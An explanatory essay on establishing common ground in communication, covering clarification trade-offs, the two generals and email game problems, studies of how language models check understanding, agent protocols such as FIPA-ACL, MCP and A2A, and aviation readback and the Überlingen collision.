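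An assistant with too little confidence asks unnecessary questions. If it is right 99% of the time but estimates only 90%, it asks a question that takes two minutes of Ruth's time to avoid an average loss of 0.6 minutes. Geib, George and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration*, argue that excessive clarification is tedious and distracting, and that a system should ask only about genuine ambiguities that matter. Some ambiguities exist only for the machine, because it lacks expectations that any human teammate would have. In their search-and-rescue example, one player asks somebody to transport the victim in Room 23, and another picks the victim up. An assistant should take this as acceptance of the request and offer useful information, such as where the victim has to go, instead of asking what the second player is doing.

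A question may also fail to expose and correct a misreading. If it succeeds with probability r, it is worth asking when r(1 − q)L > c. An echo has an r of zero when two partners use different numbering systems, so it takes time without preventing any errors. Needless confirmations can also reduce r, because someone who has approved 50 correct guesses in a row may approve the next one without reading it.

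### Why acknowledgements never produce common knowledge

More checking can't always make partners certain. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, analyse the coordinated attack problem, in which two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

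General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger reaches General B. A doesn't know that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement, which also gets through. But B doesn't know that it did, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A doesn't know whether that message arrived.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If a plan did guarantee one, the general who sent the last message to arrive before the attack couldn't tell whether it had arrived, so he would attack either way. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other would also have to attack either way. The last message was therefore unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, but without any messages B would never hear of the attack.

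Each message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows about the plan, and after the second, A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which is an endless series of these levels. They also prove that if messages can always fail to arrive, exchanging them never produces common knowledge the partners would otherwise lack, even when every message arrives.

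### The email game

In the two generals problem, each general will attack only if certain that the other will too. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a lack of common knowledge can also prevent players from coordinating when they are willing to take risks.

An invented example has a similar structure. Ruth's firm and Karim's firm can launch a product together, and they have a 50% chance of getting a licence for it. If both launch with a licence, each gains 1. A firm that launches alone or without a licence loses 2, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Only Ruth hears whether they got the licence. If they did, her computer emails Karim's, which automatically acknowledges the message. Hers then acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

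If Karim receives nothing, there is almost certainly no licence, so he stays out. Suppose Ruth's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost (probability 1%) or Karim's acknowledgement was (probability 0.99 × 1%), so the chance that Karim received nothing is slightly above one half. Launching would earn Ruth at best about 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so she stays out.

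Karim faces the same problem if he has received one message and then nothing more. His acknowledgement is slightly more likely than not to have been lost, in which case Ruth stays out, so he stays out too. The same reasoning repeats for any number of messages. After 100 messages, both know about the licence and know that the other knows, but neither launches.

The acknowledgements are part of the problem. If Ruth's computer sent a single message and Karim's was not set up to reply, Ruth would be 99% sure that he had received it. Launching would then have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 for her if he launches whenever he gets the message. With automatic replies, she is only about 50% sure that he received it when no acknowledgement arrives.

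Telling both partners directly can also help. If the licensing office wrote to both firms and each letter had a 1% chance of getting lost, a firm that received one could be 99% sure that the other had too. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a similar solution, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. The players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs involved. But according to *Faulty Communication*, the original difficulty also arises with other orders of messages, more realistic timing, and more than two players.

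### When "enough for current purposes" is enough

Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion requires far less than common knowledge. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If their connection is unreliable, they may exchange more messages before they treat the plan as common ground, or Don may telephone. They stop when they understand each other well enough to meet.

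This answers the coordinated attack problem when partners can accept a small risk and share any loss. Suppose one owner took all the gains and losses of both firms in the licence example. Ruth could launch whenever the licence came, and Karim whenever he received any message. When there was a licence, this would earn the owner 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 2 = 1.96 on average, out of a possible 2. If Ruth got no reply, she should still launch, because holding back might leave Karim to launch alone. In a common-interest game like this, the lack of common knowledge reduces the team's average payoff very little.

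The answer fails when a task requires a guarantee that nobody will act alone, since no number of messages over an unreliable channel can provide one. It can also fail when whoever acts alone bears the loss, for example when Ruth and Karim own separate firms.

Another weakness of the criterion is that it concerns what partners believe, so they can meet it and still be wrong even when no messages are lost, as Omar and the robot might after an echoed "3". Partners can stop looking for evidence once they meet the criterion, but this protects them from a mistake only if the evidence they gathered could have revealed it.

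### How often language models check

Language models have checked understanding less often than people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) took recorded conversations between people and compared the turns that models wrote with those the people had taken. GPT-3.5 asked 64.3% fewer follow-up questions than people did, on average across three collections of conversations. In teaching conversations, it asked for clarification 84.8% less often.

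The model also checked understanding at different points than people did. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means complete agreement. Average agreement between the model and people was about 11 for follow-up questions and for acknowledgements, and 0.2 for clarifications. Two people agreed with each other significantly more than a person and a model did. In a collection of emotional support conversations, GPT-4 also used significantly fewer of these checks than people did.

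These models are now several generations old, but *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) again found a gap in how often people and models ask for clarification, according to Poelitz and colleagues. Some newer products do ask, such as Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, which responds to a first request with follow-up questions. However, GPT-5.2's long exchanges with human directors in the basket game showed that more checking doesn't always help.

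Researchers can't tell whether a model asks questions at the right times just by counting them. A model that asks 85% less often than a teacher may be skipping questions worth asking, or questions that a teacher asks for other reasons, such as to make a student think. To judge the model's timing, researchers would also need to know how often it was right when it guessed instead of asking, and how much harm its mistakes did.

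Training can change how much a model checks. Poelitz and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' *CollabLLM* (2025) as finding that models collaborate better with people when developers adapt them to do more of the things that build common ground. This suggests that the low rates are not a fixed limit of language models. But a model rewarded for every question would learn to ask needless ones, just as a model trained only for brevity learned to write descriptions that nobody could use. The reward would have to account for both the user's time and the harm caused by mistakes.

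### A puzzle for people and GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether a person and a model can coordinate their actions as well as their words. A Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks, and a Worker chooses from 24 pieces, many of them similar, to build it. They communicate by typed chat. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same four pieces in different arrangements, so the pair could learn which pieces mattered and how to name them.

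The 40 participants, recruited online in the UK, each worked with GPT-4.1, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In half the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. In the other half, the Helper had only the chat. Poelitz and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label each message as a presentation, a clarification, a repair or an acceptance.

| What earlier studies of human pairs suggested | What happened with GPT-4.1 |
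|---|---|
| More correct puzzles when the Helper can see the board | Confirmed |
| Fewer errors from one puzzle to the next | No significant change, with or without the view |
| More words when the Helper can't see the board | No significant difference |
| More clarifications and repairs when the Helper can't see the board | Significantly fewer from human Helpers and AI Workers |
| A growing shared vocabulary | A small one that shrank over time |

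The fall in clarifications and repairs is the most worrying result. Errors are harder to notice without a view of the board, so questions should be more useful, but acceptances dominated these conversations. In one, a human Worker placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece, when it could have asked the Worker to describe the board.

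GPT-4.1 also failed to carry corrections forward. One human Helper told it to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece the wrong way round again, and the Helper had to repeat the correction.

Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people asked less over time because the model didn't build on their questions. That would be a sensible reaction. If a question rarely exposes or corrects an error (low r), asking may not be worth the effort even when the risk is serious. People can learn to stop checking when their partner responds badly to checks.

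People adapted to the model in one respect. Its instructions for moving pieces required identification numbers, which it mentioned in the chat. Many human Helpers adopted these numbers, writing messages such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The model, however, kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

Human Helpers used fewer words as they moved from puzzle to puzzle when they could see the board, which fits the usual pattern in human pairs. AI Helpers used fewer words only when they couldn't see the board. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the AI Helpers' drop to the model making less effort to establish understanding, so using fewer words doesn't always mean that a pair has become more efficient.

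The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view. It had no human pairs, so the comparison is with earlier experiments, many of which used speech. The higher success rate with a shared view doesn't show that those pairs had more common ground, because a Helper who can see a mistake can correct it without knowing why the Worker made it. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the findings apply only to GPT-4.1. Much stronger models have since been released, and the benchmark remains useful for testing them because it can reveal when a pair exchanges fluent confirmations while building the wrong pattern.

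### Who repairs, and what it does to results

People are also partly responsible for missing repairs. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was a machine. A person who expects a machine not to benefit from an explanation may give up sooner, even if the explanation would have helped. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* describes the opposite problem, in which the human does almost all the work of building common ground because the machine doesn't adapt. Both can happen in the same team, when the machine relies on the person to make repairs that the person doesn't think are worth making.

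Poor repair might help explain why human-AI teams often do badly. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly on decision-making tasks. Poelitz and colleagues, who cite the meta-analysis, link this result to failures to establish common ground.

The result has other possible causes, however. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If the person understands the system's advice perfectly but can't tell when it is wrong, and replaces it with her own answer in a random fifth of cases, the team is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. The team does worse than the system alone, although nobody has misunderstood anything. Better grounding might help her judge the advice, but so might feedback on past results, which Berger and colleagues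 emphasize, according to Poelitz and colleagues. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to record how people interpreted the advice as well as whether they followed it.

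## What fixed protocols settle and what they leave open

Checking understanding takes effort with every message, so partners who expect to exchange the same kinds of message many times can agree in advance on what each one means. Dafoe and colleagues describe a trade-off between the initial effort of building common ground and the effort required each time it is used. Divers' hand signs are quick to learn but limited, while American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but lets its users discuss almost anything.

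Suppose Ruth's team spends 120 minutes learning a set of calendar commands. A request in ordinary English takes three minutes on average, including time lost to misreadings, and a command takes one. If the commands cover 80% of requests, the team saves an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes per request and recovers the 120 minutes after 75 requests. If they cover only 40%, recovering the time takes 150 requests. At 80% coverage, a new colleague who spends 30 minutes learning the commands adds about 19 requests to the number needed to break even.

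With software, a developer can write a protocol once and install it in any number of copies, none of which forgets a rarely used command. Dafoe and colleagues note that hard-coded communication between machines tends to use fixed protocols that work in a single domain, such as online commerce.

### What a protocol can fix

A protocol for Ruth's calendar could contain five kinds of rule.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Problem it prevents |
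|---|---|---|
| Message format | The event number comes first, then the new starting time | The software mistakes one number for the other |
| Type of act | "Move" requests a change and "moved" reports one | The receiver carries out a change that has already happened |
| Vocabulary | 13:00 means 1 p.m. in Ruth's time zone | The parties attach different times to the same number |
| Expected reply | The receiver returns the new time or a refusal within a minute | The sender takes silence for agreement |
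| Priority | Ruth's instruction overrides a colleague's | Two people keep moving the same call |

A standard can fix some of these and leave the others to its users. Ruth's request to move her call forward an hour shows what three standards for software agents fix and what they leave open.

### Ruth's request in FIPA-ACL

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, designed a message language called FIPA-ACL. Ruth's assistant could use it to send her request to a separate calendar agent.

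| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | request | Gives the type of act |
| sender, receiver | Ruth's assistant, calendar agent | Identifies the parties |
| content | Move event 17 to 13:00 | States what the sender wants |
| language | The name of a formal language | Tells the receiver how to parse the content |
| ontology | office-calendar | Names the vocabulary that defines "move" and "event" |
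| protocol | fipa-request | Determines which replies may follow |
| conversation-id, reply-with | call-17, r1 | Links each reply to this request |
| reply-by | 12:30 | Sets a deadline for the reply |

Under the request protocol, the calendar agent can refuse or agree, and if it agrees, it must later report whether it succeeded. The protocol settles the type of act and the expected reply, but the ontology field only names a vocabulary. Someone still has to write the office-calendar vocabulary, and the developers of both agents have to implement it the same way. If one of them treats 13:00 as local time and the other as universal time, the call will be at the wrong hour even if every field is correct.

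*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPA as an early attempt to give all agents one formal language. The paper notes that FIPA relied on strong assumptions, such as that agents are cooperative and truthful. It also cites a 1998 review in which Munindar Singh complained that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate with each other.

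### The same request through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to outside tools such as calendars. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification (28 July 2026), describes how a model calls a tool. The program running the model requests a list of tools from a server. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the fields a call may contain and the type of value each takes. The model chooses a tool and fills in the fields, and the program sends the call.

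Suppose the calendar's developer has written a tool called "shift_event" with two fields. One holds the event's ID. The other, "hours", takes a number, and its free-text description, "how many hours to move the event forward", has the same ambiguity as Ruth's sentence. The model reads her sentence and enters 1, which is valid because it is a number. If the developer took "forward" to mean later, the server moves the call to 3 p.m. and returns a result marked "complete", with no error, even if Ruth meant earlier.

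The developer could replace "hours" with "new_start", which takes a date, a time and a time zone. The model would still have to guess what Ruth meant, but she could catch a wrong guess if the program followed the specification's recommendation to show users the inputs before calling the server. She would object at once to "15:00", whereas "hours: 1" would not show her the mistake.

Units can cause the same trouble. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns the temperature as a number, and only the field's description gives the unit as Celsius. Another example on the same page reports 72°F in New York. If a server put 72 into the Celsius field, an automatic check would accept it. The developer could set a maximum of 60 to catch this error, but the check would still accept 50 from a cool 50°F day, which would then be read as 50°C, or extreme heat.

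Vocabulary in MCP is also local. A tool's name only has to be unique on its own server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search" that does something different. The specification recommends that programs combining servers tell such tools apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name. It recommends against relying on the name a server gives itself, because two servers can have the same one.

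MCP does give questions and errors a standard form. If a date is in the wrong format or a value is out of range, the server can return an error that the model can use to correct the call and try again. A server can also answer a call with "input_required" and ask for a missing detail or a confirmation, according to the announcement of the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The program then repeats the call with the answer attached. But the server's developer has to decide when the server should ask, and a developer who has never noticed the two meanings of "forward" won't write a question about them.

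Even the format is not fully settled. A tool can return its result as readable content, structured data for software, or both. In a November 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that these options have confused developers and led them to build incompatible versions, and describes a planned redesign.

### Agents that can't see each other's plans

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises four objects. An agent card identifies an agent and lists what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw data, a web address or structured data. An artifact is what a task produces.

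If the client in Ruth's call has a scheduling agent, her assistant can send it a message with the text part "Please move the call forward an hour". The client's agent opens a task, which moves from submitted to working to completed, and returns an invitation for 3 p.m. as the artifact. Both agents have followed the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists a state for rejected tasks, but the client's agent has no reason to use it if it detects no ambiguity in the request.

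The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a principle that agents can collaborate without sharing their plans, internal thoughts or tools. Companies want this when their agents deal with outsiders, but it removes evidence that could expose a misunderstanding. The state "working" shows Ruth's assistant that the other agent is busy, but not whether it is working on the right thing. The invitation is better evidence, if the assistant checks its time against what Ruth wanted before telling her the job is done.

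### Standard phrases and readback in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers have used fixed phrases over the radio for decades, and accidents have shaped some of them. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Shortly before, the co-pilot of one had radioed that his aircraft was "now at take-off". The controller thought it was waiting in position, but it had already begun to roll. Controllers and pilots now say "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission to take off, and otherwise say "departure".

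Pilots must read back the safety-critical parts of an instruction, such as a new altitude, and the controller must listen and correct any mistake. This repetition is useful in aviation because the phrases have fixed meanings, so the main danger is mishearing.

Readback can still fail if nobody corrects the errors it reveals. In 1989, a controller cleared a Flying Tiger cargo aircraft near Kuala Lumpur to 2,400 feet with the words "descend two four zero zero". The crew heard "two" as "to" and read back "four zero zero". The controller didn't correct them, and the aircraft flew into a hillside, killing all four people on board. Saying "two thousand four hundred feet" would have made the mishearing much less likely.

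Such errors are rare. In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi analysed recordings of US radio traffic and found that pilots made readback errors in fewer than 1% of clearances. The remaining risk depends on how many errors controllers catch. If pilots read back one clearance in 200 incorrectly and controllers correct four out of five of those errors, one error per 1,000 clearances goes uncorrected, and a busy control centre would issue 1,000 clearances quickly.

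### Überlingen: two clear instructions in conflict

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the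 two aircraft died.

The crews differed over which instruction had priority, though everyone understood the words "climb" and "descend". If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either rule would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had used it, much as either code for the robot's lamp works if Omar and the robot share it.

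In its 2004 report, Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operating manual, for example, described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The controller was working alone that night with part of his warning equipment and his main telephone lines out of service, so a clearer priority rule would have removed only one of several causes.

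In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it conflicts with the controller's. Giving TCAS priority made sense because the units on the two aircraft coordinate with each other within seconds, whereas the controller in Zurich couldn't see the instructions they had issued. The Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message.

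Software agents need priority rules too. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, which lets the user override the model's choice. It doesn't settle what should happen if Ruth and a colleague, who both have access to the calendar, move the same meeting to different times.

### Models with a common language and no protocol

Davidson and colleagues used mazes to test whether 32 language models, all fluent in English, could agree on everything else as they went. Most of the mazes were grids of six by six cells, with a route of seven to nine steps. Each of two agents received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move and had up to 50 turns. They could describe the maze however they liked.

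Davidson and colleagues also had each model work alone, first with the whole maze and then with both half-hidden copies, to separate skill at mazes from skill at collaboration. About half the models were close to perfect with the whole maze, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the two copies. Nearly all did worse when working with another instance of themselves.

The main score is the share of the distance to the goal that the team covered. If the shortest route has eight steps and a team stops two steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The table shows some of the results for pairs of identical models.

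| Model | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Some failures came from differing representations. In one game, a Grok-3 agent gave each cell's row before its column without saying so, and its partner, another copy of Grok-3, read the column first. The agents agreed that the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), but this didn't expose the mismatch because those coordinates are the same in either order. Only six of the 36 cells in a six-by-six grid have this property. Labeling the coordinates of almost any other cell, as in "row 1, column 2", would have exposed the problem.

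Success also depended on which agent spoke first. When o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair solved 52% of mazes, compared with 31% when GPT-4.1-mini opened. In the opening message that Davidson and colleagues reproduce, o3 defined a coordinate system, fixed the starting position and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained only the map's symbols. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly adopted its partner's looser style.

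In a further test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weaker model took over its side. This greatly improved the weaker pair's results. The message couldn't have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote it. In effect, it gave the pair a small protocol to follow. Bringing o3 in later helped less, apparently because the weaker agents had already settled into poor habits.

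### How much of the gap is due to different representations

Davidson and colleagues also scored conversations for signs of grounding, such as whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Across 53 pairings, this score had a correlation of 0.69 with the outcome, accounting for just under half of the variation. But language models did the scoring, and stronger models may both ground more and navigate better. Davidson and colleagues still found an association after adjusting for model strength, though they caution against treating it as causal. Sharing a map also gives a partner both new information and a common way of describing it, so the score can't show how much each contributed.

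A more direct test would be to tell both agents at the start to give the row first, then the column, counting from 1 at the top left. If most of the gap disappeared, differing coordinate conventions would be the main cause. Davidson and colleagues didn't include this condition, and their tests with o3's opening message are the nearest substitute.

Other problems clearly contributed. Some agents misread their own maps or kept asking to confirm a move they had already agreed on. Claude Sonnet 4's result is too low because the model sometimes let the two agents explore separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid but the scoring couldn't handle.

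Even in 2025, not every model showed this gap. GPT-5 solved nearly every maze with a copy of itself, and Davidson and colleagues attribute its few recorded failures to the scoring. Its performance also dropped little on eight-by-eight and ten-by-ten grids. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table, so it is a poor guide to current systems. But it does show that a model can write good English and solve a task alone, yet fail to set up the shared description it needs to solve that task with a partner.

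All the maze teams consisted of AI agents. Vishwarupe and colleagues borrowed the term "collaboration gap" for human-AI work in 2026, but they interviewed practitioners and didn't repeat the maze test or measure a gap with people.

### How much to fix in advance

Davidson and colleagues argue against relying on fixed protocols because nobody can define one for every situation that agents will meet, and there is no way to force agents that belong to different parties to follow it.

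The argument about enforcement is the weaker one, because developers often adopt a standard voluntarily when it connects them to many others. The MCP project reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, which shows that a standard can spread widely without an enforcer. However, the number of downloads isn't the number of users, and developers can follow the format while giving a word such as "forward" different meanings.

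The argument that fixed protocols can't cover everything people need to say is much stronger. A calendar protocol with commands to move and cancel events can't express "Move it if the client sounds annoyed". In aviation, pilots and controllers switch to plain language when no standard phrase fits, so international rules require them to show that they can speak and understand ordinary English, or another language used on the radio, as well as the set phrases.

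Fixed rules also put a burden on people that they don't put on software, because a person has to learn the rules, remember them under pressure and notice which ones apply. The crew of Air Inter 148 had a panel with precisely defined modes, but the aircraft still descended far too fast. A more precise protocol can therefore increase the risk of error if it gives people more modes and codes to tell apart. A person is usually better off choosing from labelled options or confirming a time in full than memorising a command language.

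The practitioners Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed fix formats, narrow the task and divide the work into smaller stages, which reduces how much the person and the model have to keep track of together. Within each stage, the practitioners still use ordinary language.

Fixed rules are most valuable, and so probably worth setting first, where messages are frequent, a misreading would have serious consequences, and people can foresee what they will need to say. Times, units, coordinates and the priority of instructions often meet these conditions, but the reasons for a request rarely do. When no standard exists, an opening message like o3's can set a convention for coordinates for a single task.

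However, combining fixed fields with free text creates a new ambiguity. Ruth might enter 13:00 as the new time and add the note "an hour later, please". Each part is clear, but they contradict each other. The protocol needs a rule for which part counts, or it must require the receiver to ask before acting.
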